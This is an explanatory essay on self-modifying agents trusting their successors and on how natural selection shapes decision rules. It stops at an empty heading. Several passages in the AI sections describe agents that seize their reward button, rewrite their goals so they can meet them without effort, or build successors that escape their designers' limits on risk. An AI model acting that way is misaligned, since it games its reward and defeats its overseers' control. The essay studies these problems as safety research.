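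Proof remains attractive because the risk of a mistake grows with each change. One participant in a discussion of the obstacle imagined a person running as a computer program who makes a billion changes to his own mind. To keep the total risk of disaster below 1%, he would have to keep the risk from each change below about one in 100 billion. The participant knew of no way to reach such confidence except formally verified proof. But a proof covers only what its axioms describe, and nobody has axioms for most of what such a person would care about.

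### Trust without proof of every act

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can expect its successor to do well without proving that every conclusion the successor reaches will be true. Demski explains that he lost interest in the Löbian approach for this reason in a comment on his *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), an invitation to work on tiling.

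Earlier work let probabilistic agents reason about themselves by giving them a "reflective oracle", which can predict the output of any computation, including the agent's own. Demski objects that this makes trust too easy, since anyone can trust an agent whose every action they can predict.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later self. The definition is relative to a set of possible modifications. They then prove three theorems about updateless agents and describe these results as mathematical sketches.

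All three assume that the problem is fair, in much the same sense as Yudkowsky's decision-determined problems, because an environment could otherwise reward agents for rewriting themselves. In the simplest theorem, fairness means that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Suppose a robot's policy is to alter its circuits with a soldering iron and then act as the new circuits make it act. The robot could instead pretend to use the iron and then choose to act in the same way. The two policies have the same value, so no policy that involves self-modification is strictly better than every policy that doesn't.

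This settles the matter for an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation, but such an agent never has to trust anyone. A more realistic updateless agent works out its response to each observation when the observation arrives. It still judges each response from its prior, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and must then choose again, knowing that this is its second try. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to pressing red on the other occasion, red is worth $5 × r and green is worth $10 × (1 − r). It therefore presses red if r exceeds two thirds, although always pressing green would be better, so it has good reason to rewrite itself.

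Their second theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the agent never falls into such traps, which they find unsatisfying because it comes close to assuming the result. The third gives the agent an argument. It considers edits that force the agent to make one particular choice on some other occasion:

value of making the edit
= value of pretending to make it, and then making the forced choice anyway
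≤ value of the best pair of choices
≤ value of the best choice now, leaving the other choice to the agent's usual rule

The agent therefore has nothing to gain from the edit. It doesn't need to know what it will choose on the other occasion, only that it will choose by the same rule. But to reach the last line, it must expect that rule to do as well as the best pair of choices. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this is almost what Vingean reflection was supposed to avoid.

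An unsigned draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short of the best pair by at most a small amount, then it follows directly from the chain above that an edit can look better than leaving the code alone by at most that amount. The draft also claims that the gap shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns, but its argument for this is much longer and needs independent checking.

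The theorem is also limited to edits that change a single response and that the agent is certain will work. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), his later paper *Communication & Trust* drops the separate category of self-modifying acts. Instead, any act may disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability that the agent estimates. This suits a physical agent better, since a robot can damage its circuits by walking into a wall.

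Demski has since given updateless agents a lower priority. His profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, is titled *Abram Demski* and describes a model of trust between two "logical inductors", which assign probabilities to mathematical claims before they can prove them and improve these estimates over time. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress. Demski wants to know when the first should trust the second. His theorems deal with an agent that does not modify itself, so they do not show how it could recognise a better reasoner of a different kind.

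### Why a rewritten agent might keep its goals

A successor that reasons better is no use to an agent if it pursues different goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be met if later versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for an agent that judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour. An agent that doesn't do both can rewrite itself in harmful ways.

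Suppose a chess program is designed to win as many of its next 100 games as possible. It can leave its code alone and win 60. It can install a better search method and win 80. Or it can change its utility function to give every game full marks regardless of the result, after which it will play carelessly and win 5. The table shows how it would score these options under the three definitions of value that Everitt and colleagues compare.

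| Option | Judged by the utility function it will have later | Judged by its present function, ignoring effects on its behaviour | Judged by its present function, foreseeing those effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Install the better search | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Award full marks for every game | 100 | 60 | 5 |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it scores its options as in the first column of numbers. Such an agent changes its goal to one it can meet without effort. An "ignorant" agent assumes it will go on playing as it does now, so it rates all three options equally and may ruin itself by accident. Only the "realistic" agent predicts that awarding itself full marks would mean 55 fewer wins.

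Their theorem concerns agents that already choose perfectly. It shows that a realistic agent won't harm itself by self-modifying, but it doesn't show that an imperfect agent will find improvements. It also assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to its code. If someone can read the code, an agent can have good reason to change its goals. For example, Parfit's hitchhiker could save his life by coming to value honesty for its own sake, if the driver could see the change.

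An agent can also cheat without changing its utility function. If its utility is the number of times somebody presses a reward button, it can seize the button. *Embedded Agency* contrasts such an agent with one that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. Dewey's agent has a component that scores outcomes, and it uses the current version of that component to score each plan. A plan to tamper with the component gets a low score because the result has no value by the current version's standards. But somebody still has to specify what the agent should value.

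### Whether capable agents tend to become more rational

In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger set out the "convergent rationality thesis", the idea that as an AI system's capabilities grow without limit, so does its rationality. He thought disagreement about it might underlie many disputes over the dangers of AI. He didn't claim that every increase in capability must make a system more rational, and he admitted that the thesis was not yet precise enough to accept or reject outright.

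One argument for it is that the simplest solution to a complex enough task may be a program that pursues goals. Training that selects any successful program could then produce a goal-directed one, even if its designers did not intend this. In another argument, Krueger imagines a learning agent that can consider only a narrow range of hypotheses about the world. He expects that, with enough computing power and experience, the agent would find ways around this limit, first by using resources in its environment and eventually by modifying itself.

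Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought AI systems would probably become more goal-directed, but mainly because people want to achieve goals and will build systems to help them. He doubted that much of the thesis would hold without those human purposes. Both men accepted that a very capable system could keep some biases without trying to correct them.

They also discussed an agent that at every moment cares only about the next five seconds. Two seconds from now, it will care about two further seconds that don't matter to it now. Shah agreed that such an agent is less rational than one with consistent preferences. If it could rewrite itself, it would build a successor that cares only about the original five seconds. This would remove the inconsistency but make the agent no more farsighted. Son of CDT is similarly limited, which is why Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement has several stable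 end points.

Outside AI, greater capability doesn't always bring coherence. In a later discussion, one participant agreed with survey respondents that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. Another replied that the AI industry is deliberately seeking the kind of intelligence that amounts to long-term coherence. If so, AI systems may become more rational because people select for rationality, as Shah expected, whether or not capability alone would make them so.

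### Trusting an agent and trusting what it would build

Scott Garrabrant showed that a bounded agent's successor is in effect its updateless version. He also called the idea of building "son of X", the successor that an agent X would create, unmotivated. He argued that a designer with good reason to want that successor would describe it directly rather than as the offspring of an agent she likes less.

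A commenter asked why this should count against building X. He argued that if people trust X's decisions, they should trust its decision to replace itself, and if they don't, they are in trouble anyway. He agreed that son of X is unsatisfying to theorise about. He also expected some disadvantage from starting with an inferior decision theory, but thought other problems in designing AI systems were far more pressing.

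His argument works if trust in X covers every decision X might make. Someone who thinks CDT is right to treat old predictions as fixed can accept the successor it builds, but anyone who thinks this is a mistake already distrusts one class of X's decisions, and the rewrite would carry that mistake into all the successor's later dealings.

Nick Bostrom has used the term "competence gap" for the possibility that an AI system will be able to improve itself before it can solve the tiling problem or weigh the risks as people would have wished. Such a system could make excellent everyday decisions and still choose its successor recklessly. The commenter might reply that a system which cannot judge a rewrite should know better than to attempt one, but knowing that is a separate skill, and good everyday decisions are little evidence that the system has it.

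Even when an agent is competent, its designers may have good grounds to trust its ordinary choices but not its choice of successor. One example is a design called a quantilizer. It takes a set of plans that its designers consider safe on average, ranks them by estimated value and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. Even if all the errors in its estimates lie within that 1%, the average overestimate there is at most 100 times the average for the whole set, so the designers can limit the risk from its ordinary choices. But according to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that choose plans this way. It could choose a successor that always takes the plan with the highest estimate, and the designers' limit on the risk would no longer apply.

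## How natural selection shapes policies and goals

An agent that rewrites itself has to judge its successor in advance. In natural selection nobody does any judging. Creatures differ in how they respond to what they observe, their offspring mostly respond as they did, and the kinds that leave more offspring become more common. If a type makes up a share p of the population, its share in the next generation is

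p × (average offspring of that type) / (average offspring in the whole population)

A type that leaves 5% more offspring than average increases its share of the population by 5% each generation, whatever the cause of its success. The same applies to whole policies. A creature that responds well to snakes and badly to leopards passes on both habits, so the number of its descendants depends on both together.

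Economists often describe evolution as a designer who picks the best creature. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, use this language but say they do not believe evolution literally solves a maximisation problem. They assume that creatures inherit their ways of choosing, mutation supplies enough variety, and a type's success does not depend on how common it is. Under these assumptions, the type with the highest expected fitness takes over, so a theorist can predict the outcome by asking what a designer would have chosen.

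### When each individual runs its own risks

In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when selection would favour creatures that update their beliefs on evidence and then maximise expected utility. He imagines an animal feeding where there may be a snake, a leopard or no predator. The table shows how many offspring the animal can expect from each act.

| Act | No predator (chance 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
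|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and feed | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

An animal with no further information does best to stay, which is worth 5. Now suppose it always gets a warning when a predator is near, but not which kind of predator it is. With three possible acts for each of two signals, there are nine policies. An animal that ignores the warning still averages 5. A very cautious animal, which flees when warned because fleeing guarantees at least 1, averages 5.67. But after a warning, the predator is a snake two times in three, so climbing is worth 2.67 on average and fleeing only 1.33. An animal that climbs when warned and otherwise stays averages 6.33, the highest of any policy.

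Okasha proves that this holds in general. Let x be a signal, k a state of the world, and n(a, k) the average offspring from act a in state k. The mean offspring of a policy π is

Σₓ P(x) × [ Σₖ P(k | x) × n(π(x), k) ]

Each signal has its own bracket, so the best policy picks the best act after every signal, as in the example of the commuter with the umbrella.

A creature can achieve this by starting with accurate probabilities, updating them on each signal by Bayes' rule, and choosing the act with the highest expected number of offspring. No other combination of an updating rule and a choice rule does better. Peter Brown and Patrick Maher had already shown that an agent who will maximise expected utility after a signal does best to update this way. Okasha's result is stronger because it doesn't assume that the creature maximises expected utility or even has beliefs.

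But the proof concerns only the creature's behaviour. Okasha points out that an animal following the rule "run at this signal, otherwise stay" may behave exactly as a Bayesian would without representing anything. Selection for good behaviour doesn't by itself distinguish such an animal from one that reasons.

Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that an artificial agent whose average performance under uncertainty is close to the best possible must have a model of its world and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. If the same is true of animals, one that has to cope with many uncertain situations could not rely on a few reflexes, although one that faces a single recurring danger might. The theorems do not show whether natural selection would produce a successful agent.

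Okasha's argument also requires a large population whose members face risks independently. If 3,000 animals each have a one-in-three chance of meeting a snake in a given year, about 1,000 will meet one. The lineage's actual average is then close to its expected average, so selection favors the policy with the higher mean. The risk of a harsh winter is not independent, because it affects every animal at once.

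### When a whole lineage shares the same weather

Suppose each year is equally likely to be good or bad, and each creature lives for one year. It can gamble, which produces 4 offspring in a good year and none in a bad one, or play safe, which produces 1.5 on average in any year. Gambling produces 2 offspring on average, so it gives each individual a higher expected number. If every creature had its own good or bad luck, a large lineage of gamblers would double each generation and soon outnumber those that play safe.

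A lineage of gamblers dies out in its first bad year if all its members share the same weather. The table shows how lineages with different proportions of gamblers fare.

| Members that gamble | Average offspring, good year | Average offspring, bad year | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| One in five | 2.0 | 1.2 | × 1.549 |
| Half | 2.75 | 0.75 | × 1.436 |
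| All | 4 | 0 | Extinct |

Populations grow by multiplication, so one good year and one bad year together multiply the second lineage by 2.0 × 1.2 = 2.4. Its average growth factor per generation is the square root of 2.4, or about 1.549, the highest that any proportion of gamblers achieves. After fifty good years and fifty bad ones, this lineage is about 25 times as large as one that started at the same size and always played safe.

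The mean is misleading here because it includes very rare cases in which a gambling lineage becomes enormous. Over ten generations, a gambling lineage grows 1,024-fold (2^10) on average, against about 58-fold for one that plays safe. But it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of growing about a million-fold, and otherwise it goes extinct.

Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the long-run growth rate of a lineage is the expected logarithm of its average offspring:

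Σₖ P(k) × ln[ Σₓ P(x | k) × n(π(x), k) ]

Here k is the state that all creatures share, such as the weather, and x is the signal that each creature gets individually. The average inside the logarithm is over all members of the lineage, who may have received different signals.

*A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) works out what this implies for attitudes to risk. In a fixed environment, selection favours the type with the most expected offspring, and the resulting choices obey expected utility theory. In a variable environment, it favours a type that is less averse to its own risks than to risks it shares with everyone else. Such a type may even choose a gamble that gives it a lower chance of reaching any given number of offspring. Suppose a private gamble gives each individual a 49% chance of 4 offspring and otherwise none, while a shared gamble gives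 everyone the same outcome, with a 50% chance of 4 offspring each and otherwise none. An individual considering only its own odds would take the shared gamble. But a large lineage that takes the private gamble grows by a factor of about 1.96 each generation, while one that takes the shared gamble dies out the first time it fails.

In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha argues that evolution is more closely linked to theories that depart from expected utility than to expected utility theory itself. Alan Grafen and Philip Curry, however, restore expected utility by measuring a creature's offspring relative to the population average in the same year. In a population where one in five gambles, the average is 2 offspring in a good year and 1.2 in a bad one. A gambler gets twice the average in a good year and nothing in a bad one, for a mean of 1. A creature that plays safe gets 0.75 times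 the average in a good year and 1.25 times in a bad one, also for a mean of 1. Neither act has an advantage, so the mixture is stable.

A creature that counted its absolute offspring could get the same result by acting as if good years came only 37.5% of the time, since gambling would then also be worth 1.5. Selection could therefore favour creatures that act on false probabilities. Good and bad years are equally common in this example, but a creature that used those true probabilities to maximise its own offspring would belong to a lineage that dies out.

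Okasha doubts that animals can tell shared risks from private ones or know how the rest of the population is doing. He expects them to rely on their absolute number of offspring as a rough guide, and says that evidence of animals responding differently to the two kinds of risk would refute him. There is some evidence that people do. Sadowski and Sarver (2024), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, cite an experiment in which Oprea and Robalino found that preferences like those Robson predicted are common. But as Sadowski and Sarver acknowledge, a laboratory holds only a small number of people, so the experiments do not reproduce the theory's conditions. Subjects who behave as the theory predicts may be applying habits that developed elsewhere.

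The effect also depends on how suddenly a shared event strikes. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, study populations that reproduce continuously, and distinguish changes in birth and death rates from disasters that kill many creatures at once. Changes in the rates produce the same attitude to shared and private risk, because growth rates at successive moments add up and only their average matters. Only disasters make creatures less tolerant of shared risk than of private risk. The gamblers in the table die out because each bad year wipes out a whole generation, so the example would not apply to a species that only breeds more slowly in bad weather.

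### Why the best act can depend on other signals

In the formula for shared risk, all the policy's acts appear inside the same logarithm, so the value of an act after one signal depends on what the policy does after the other signals.

Suppose, in the same example, that one creature in five hatches early each year, and that hatching early reveals nothing about the weather. If the late hatchers play safe, the early ones should gamble, because the lineage then grows by a factor of 1.549 instead of 1.5. If the late hatchers gamble, the early ones should play safe, because the lineage then grows by a factor of about 1.025 instead of dying out. The best choice for an early hatcher therefore depends on what the late hatchers do, even though it has the same information and options in both cases.

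This depends on the signal being private. If the whole lineage hatched early in some years and late in others, everyone in a given year would have the same signal. The long-run growth rate would then be

Σₓ P(x) × [ Σₖ P(k | x) × ln n(π(x), k) ]

Each signal has its own bracket again, so the best policy picks the best act for each signal separately. In the example, every creature should play safe in every year.

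Sadowski and Sarver prove a general version of the result for private signals and illustrate it with an urn based on a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. The urn contains one black ball and two others, which are equally likely to be both red, both yellow, or one of each. Every creature draws its own ball from an urn with the same contents. Each creature learns only whether its own ball is yellow, and if it isn't, must bet on black or red. A winning bet brings three offspring and a losing bet none.

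| What happens to creatures with a yellow ball | Growth if the others bet on black | Growth if the others bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| They get nothing | × 1 | Extinct |
| They bet on yellow and win | × 1.82 | × 2 |

A creature that knows its ball is not yellow has an even chance of winning whether it bets on red or black. Yet it should bet on red if creatures with yellow balls win, and on black if they get nothing. Red and yellow balls together always make up two thirds of the urn, so if yellow balls win, two thirds of a lineage that bets on red will win whatever the urn contains. If yellow balls get nothing, a lineage that bets on red could die out, because an urn with two yellow balls has no red ones.

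Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it judged best beforehand. They say it satisfies "consequentialism" if its choice after a signal does not depend on what it would have received after a different signal. Selection under shared risk favours creatures that are dynamically consistent and sometimes violate consequentialism. Such a creature does what was best ex ante for its lineage, even where its own ex post prospects give it no reason to.

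In Sadowski and Sarver's formula, the favoured creatures revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, but they also care how their own success correlates with that of others of the same type. The other signals are not merely hypothetical, because other members of the lineage receive them in the same season. Without shared uncertainty, a creature in their basic model has no reason to consider those signals.

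A lineage may also need its members to choose at random, and Sadowski and Sarver show that the timing of that choice matters. In their example, each farmer plants a crop suited to either rain or dry weather, and buys equipment designed for one of the two crops. He gets 2 units of growth if his crop suits both the weather and his equipment, and 1 otherwise. Rain and dry weather are equally likely. If all the farmers plant the same crop with the right equipment, the community grows by a factor of about 1.41 a year. If each tosses a coin first and buys the matching equipment, half of them succeed in any weather and the community grows by a factor of 1.5. If they choose the crop at random only after buying equipment, many have the wrong kind, and the factor falls to 1.25. The community therefore grows fastest when individuals differ early enough to prepare for the choice they will make.

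### Why creatures inherit goals as well as reflexes

A reflex works when the same situation recurs for many generations, but Robson and Samuelson argue that creatures often face choices too new for selection to have shaped a response. Drive-through breakfasts, for example, are too recent for anyone to have inherited a liking for them, but people inherited the pleasure of satisfying hunger and can work out for themselves where to get breakfast.

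People want food for its own sake, even though only descendants count in selection. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain that a clever creature that wanted only offspring, and treated food as a means to that end, would need to know everything relevant to its reproduction. Many generations of ancestors did better when they ate well, and it would be wasteful for each individual to rediscover this. But only the individual can know where the food is today. A desire for food combines both kinds of information, because the ancestors' experience is built into the desire and the individual uses its own knowledge to satisfy it.

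Rayo and Robson consider two alternatives. A creature could be born knowing all the relevant facts, but people are not born knowing, for example, that a child benefits if its parents' immune systems are compatible. They find that compatible mates smell good. A creature could instead inherit an instruction for every situation it might observe, but the list would be immense, and Rayo and Robson suggest that a creature that draws its own conclusions is probably more efficient.

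They prove that, under certain conditions, selection can achieve the best possible result with a utility function of a simple form:

utility = offspring + a direct reward or penalty for the act itself

Suppose the number of offspring a creature has falls by half the square of the difference between how much it eats and the best amount. Its own evidence suggests that the best amount is 6. Its ancestors' experience suggests 10 and is three times as reliable, so the best combined estimate is 9. The creature cannot consult its ancestors' experience, but selection can give it an appetite that subtracts 1.5 × (amount eaten − 10)² from its utility. It then balances this appetite against its own evidence and eats 9. The more reliable the ancestors' experience is compared with the creature's own evidence, the stronger the appetite should be.

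By its own estimate, this creature gives up some offspring in order to eat more. If the estimate is incomplete in the way described, it does not actually lose any. But it can if the environment changes. Suppose the best amount falls to 4 and the creature's evidence shows this correctly. It will still eat 8.5, because its appetite has not changed. The appetite reflects earlier conditions, like the prior that an agent fixes when it rewrites itself, and learning does not remove it as it would a mistaken belief.

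Robson and Samuelson add that selection may favour creatures that are wrong about their own future satisfaction. They assume that the brain can produce feelings of only limited strength, and that a creature may choose wrongly between options that feel almost equally good. If a scale of feeling from 0 to 1 covers outcomes from 0 to 100, a difference of one unit changes the feeling by only 0.01. If the scale covers only outcomes from 40 to 50, the same difference changes the feeling by 0.1 and is much easier to notice. It therefore helps if the scale shifts to cover the outcomes at stake in the next decision, which means that a creature that has just done well should become harder to please.

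However, a creature that foresaw that its feelings would adjust would see less point in doing well. Selection therefore favours a creature whose feelings adjust but which does not expect them to. Robson and Samuelson suggest that this explains why people expect to be much happier in California, although those who live there are no happier than anyone else. Such a creature makes choices that are good for its fitness because it has false beliefs about how it will feel. Whether it is rational depends on whether we judge its choices by their effect on its descendants or by whether they bring the satisfaction it hoped for.

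### Choice rules tested across many problems

A creature's goals may also need to compensate for weaknesses in its beliefs. Galeazzi and Franke (2017), in *Smart Representations*, tested this by having decision rules compete across many randomly generated problems. Each creature kept one general rule for every problem, whereas most biological models examine behaviour in a single fixed situation.

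They compared the goal of fitness itself with the goal of avoiding regret, where the regret of an act is how far it falls short of the best act for the state that actually occurs. They also compared precise and imprecise beliefs. A creature with precise beliefs treats all states as equally likely, while one with imprecise beliefs has no probabilities, so it considers every possible distribution and picks the act whose worst case is best.

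Suppose one act brings 1 unit of fitness in the first state and 0 in the second, while another brings 0 in the first and 2 in the second. For a creature with imprecise beliefs that cares about fitness itself, the acts are equally good, because each brings 0 at worst. A creature that wants to avoid regret chooses the second act, because it could miss only 1 unit that way, compared with 2 if it chose the first.

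For creatures acting alone, Galeazzi and Franke generated 100,000 problems, each with two to ten acts and two to ten states. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 10. The average results were as follows:

| Goal | Belief | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | Precise | 6.661 |
| Avoiding regret | Precise | 6.661 |
| Avoiding regret | Imprecise | 6.318 |
| Fitness itself | Imprecise | 6.237 |

Creatures with precise beliefs make the same choices whether they aim to maximise fitness or minimise regret, because an act that maximises expected fitness also minimises expected regret. When beliefs are imprecise, creatures that aim to minimise regret do better than those that aim to maximise fitness. Selection can therefore favour a goal other than fitness if creatures sometimes cannot assign precise probabilities.

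Creatures with precise beliefs had the highest scores, as one would expect, because the simulation really did make every state equally likely. The result therefore doesn't show that creatures do better without probabilities. The simulation also compares the goals only for creatures that focus on the worst case, so a creature that handled its uncertainty in some other way might gain nothing from regret.

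Galeazzi and Franke found a similar pattern in games between two creatures, and they proved for a broad class of two-act games that avoiding regret beats caring directly about fitness when beliefs are imprecise. They also simulated a population in which goals and beliefs mutate separately. It settled with about 40% of creatures holding precise beliefs and avoiding regret, and 29% holding precise beliefs and caring directly about fitness. These two types behave identically in every game, but a mutation that makes beliefs imprecise does less harm to creatures that avoid regret. Selection can therefore favour one inner mechanism over another even when both currently produce the same behaviour, which complicates Okasha's point that selection acts only on what creatures do.

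Some of these advantages are very small. For games with more acts, Galeazzi and Franke assumed that creatures lack probabilities only 2% of the time. Avoiding regret was then the only stable goal, but its fitness advantage was about 0.002, when average fitness was 6.9. In a real population, chance could easily outweigh a difference this small.

### Noise and the individual as a coalition

An essay from 2026, *Fruit of Preterition*, takes this limit on selection as its starting point. Creatures of equal fitness leave different numbers of offspring by luck, and luck matters more in small populations. If a type has a fitness advantage of s and the effective size of the population is N, selection can reliably pick out the advantage only when

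s × N ≥ 1

The regret-avoiding creatures' advantage of 0.002 in 6.9 is about 0.03%, so in a population smaller than roughly 3,500, they would spread or disappear mostly by chance.

The essay argues that this noise can help lineages that do better in the long run. Suppose a trait lowers each individual's fitness by 0.01% but spares the lineage a 1% loss by helping it adapt when conditions change. In a population of more than 10,000, selection would remove the trait because it harms individuals. In one of fewer than 100, noise would drown out even the benefit to the lineage. Between these sizes, the harm is too small to matter and the benefit is large enough for the trait to spread, so evolution would look as if it had planned ahead. The essay calls this derivation very heuristic, and says that most such traits are probably nearly neutral at first and become useful only later.

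Its most vivid example is of tribes that live either in a garden or on a heath. Life in the garden multiplies a tribe by 10 each generation, but each generation there is a 1% chance that a disaster kills everyone there. Life on the heath multiplies a tribe by only 1.1 but is safe. In the long run, only the heath tribes survive. However, if they shared limited space with the garden tribes, noise could not protect them in the meantime. Starting from equal numbers, they would be outnumbered by almost four billion to one after ten generations, and the garden usually lasts much longer than that, so they would need a refuge of their own. More generally, the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate has to survive long enough for that advantage to take effect.

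The essay then discusses how individuals come to exist. A cell or an animal contains many genes and other parts that copy themselves, and each could in principle spread at the expense of the rest. On this account, groups of cooperating replicators became individuals by excluding outsiders, policing members that exploited the group, and suppressing competition among themselves. Once the members could reproduce only together, selection began to act on the group as a unit.

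The policing need not be complete. Suppose a gene gains a fitness advantage of s within its host and reduces the host's fitness by r × s. The gene can spread if its own gain is large enough for selection among genes to detect, while the harm is too small for selection among hosts to detect:

1 / (number of competing genes) ≤ s ≤ 1 / (r × number of hosts)

With a million competing genes, 10,000 hosts and equal gain and harm (r = 1), any advantage between one in a million and one in 10,000 qualifies. An individual built this way will always contain some minor conflicts. In the essay's terms, it will be slightly incoherent, because its parts work against each other in ways that harm it. More selection does not steadily remove this incoherence, because selection acts only on conflicts with large enough effects, and only where removing them does more good than harm.

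This part of the argument rests on ordinary population genetics and is plausible. The essay also makes a bolder claim, that incoherence persists because competition among the parts produces the variety a lineage needs to adapt. One of its examples is introns, stretches of parasitic DNA that evolved the ability to splice themselves out of genes and were probably the ancestors of splicing machinery that cells now depend on. The example shows that a parasite can eventually benefit its host's descendants, but not that hosts tolerated it for that reason, since they may have been unable to get rid of it. The essay claims only that such effects are possible in principle, and it allows that some of the examples may have other causes. To test the bolder claim, biologists would have to check whether lineages that strictly suppress competition among their parts adapt more slowly than similar lineages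 that allow more of it.

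## How selection produces cooperation, trustworthiness and retaliation

When what an animal gains from an interaction depends on how its partner behaves, selection can favour animals that give up something they could have kept. This can happen if animals meet their own type more often than they would by chance, which is called assortment, or if others can predict what an animal will do. In both cases, the animal keeps a commitment that a causal decision theorist who cared only about its own offspring would break.

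### Assortment and evidential expected utility

Suppose creatures from a large population pair up at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The payoffs are the same as in the game against a copy, but now they count offspring. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When a share p of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2p offspring and defectors average 2p + 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows that the share of cooperators then falls in every generation, whatever it was at the start. A causal decision theorist makes the same calculation when it faces a player whose choice it cannot affect.

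The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, worked out what changes when the pairs do not form at random. Write P(C | C) for the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and P(C | D) for the chance that a defector's partner does. The averages become:

cooperators: 2 × P(C | C)
defectors: 1 + 2 × P(C | D)

The degree of assortment, r, is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does, or P(C | C) − P(C | D). Cooperators out-reproduce defectors by 2r − 1, so they spread when r exceeds one half.

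For example, suppose one creature in ten cooperates, and each creature meets its own type six times in ten and a random partner otherwise. Cooperators have cooperating partners 64% of the time and average 1.28 offspring, while defectors have cooperating partners 4% of the time and average 1.08. The cooperators' lead of 0.2 offspring stays the same as they become more common, so they take over if r does not change.

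In a later paper, Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, sets out the general formulas for the fitness of a strategy B, where A ranges over the strategies a partner may follow:

random pairing: Σ P(A) × fitness of B against A
assorted pairing: Σ P(A | B) × fitness of B against A

The first has the form of expected utility in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory. The second has the form that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave it in *The Logic of Decision*, where the probabilities are conditional on the act. Jeffrey's is the standard version of EDT. Against an imperfect copy that makes the same choice with probability m, P(C | C) is m and P(C | D) is 1 − m, so r is 2m − 1. This exceeds one half exactly when m exceeds three quarters, which is also the threshold above which an evidential reasoner cooperates.

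The conditional probabilities here are proportions of actual pairs, so cooperators can spread even if they do not reason evidentially and their behaviour does not cause their partners to cooperate. If creatures are always paired with close copies of themselves, causal reasoners defect against each other and average 1 offspring, while cooperators average 2. Each cooperator would still have had one more offspring if it alone had defected.

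Selection also resembles evidential decision theory in the tobacco companies' story, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. If the cancer killed people before they had children, smokers would leave fewer offspring than non-smokers, and smoking would become rarer even though it harmed nobody. This selection would not affect people who smoked because of a different gene unconnected with cancer.

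Assortment also changes the test for whether a strategy can last. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, it does better than any rare alternative. The standard test assumes random pairing. Skyrms replaces this test with a variant of ratifiability, a condition Jeffrey added to his theory because of cases like Newcomb's problem. As Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, a ratifiable act is, informally, one that is optimal if chosen. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has decided to take only box B is nearly certain that it is full. Given that belief, taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable.

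The evolutionary variant tests a strategy by assuming that nearly everyone in the population follows it, then calculating average payoffs from the proportions of pairs that would occur. Suppose nearly everyone cooperates and r is 0.6. Cooperators average about 2. A rare defector meets a cooperator only 40% of the time and averages 1.8, so cooperation passes the test. In Jeffrey's version, an agent who has decided to cooperate with a twin can still imagine defecting while the twin cooperates. Defecting would yield 3 rather than 2, so cooperation fails.

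Skyrms concludes that selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the partner does. With perfect correlation, selection must favour a strategy that has the strictly highest payoff when both players follow it. Being favoured by selection doesn't make a strategy rational for an individual to follow. The philosopher Elliott Sober has pointed out that cooperation can evolve through correlation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma even though defecting is still the rational choice.

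The threshold of one half is a case of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton developed to explain why animals help their relatives. In the payoffs above, cooperating costs a creature 1 and benefits its partner by 2. More generally, cooperation spreads when

r × benefit > cost

If a dominant gene for cooperation is rare and a creature plays with a sibling, r is one half, so cooperators and defectors do equally well. If helping took slightly less from the helper, siblings would help each other.

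Skyrms warns against the popular shortcut of adding r times the partner's payoff to each player's own. In one game, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. Among clones, r is 1, so the shortcut raises the payoffs to 6 each for two cooperators, 4 each for two defectors and 8 each for a mixed pair. It therefore predicts a population containing both types. But clones never form mixed pairs, so cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2, which is the result that the conditional probabilities of meeting each type give directly.

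### Where the assortment comes from

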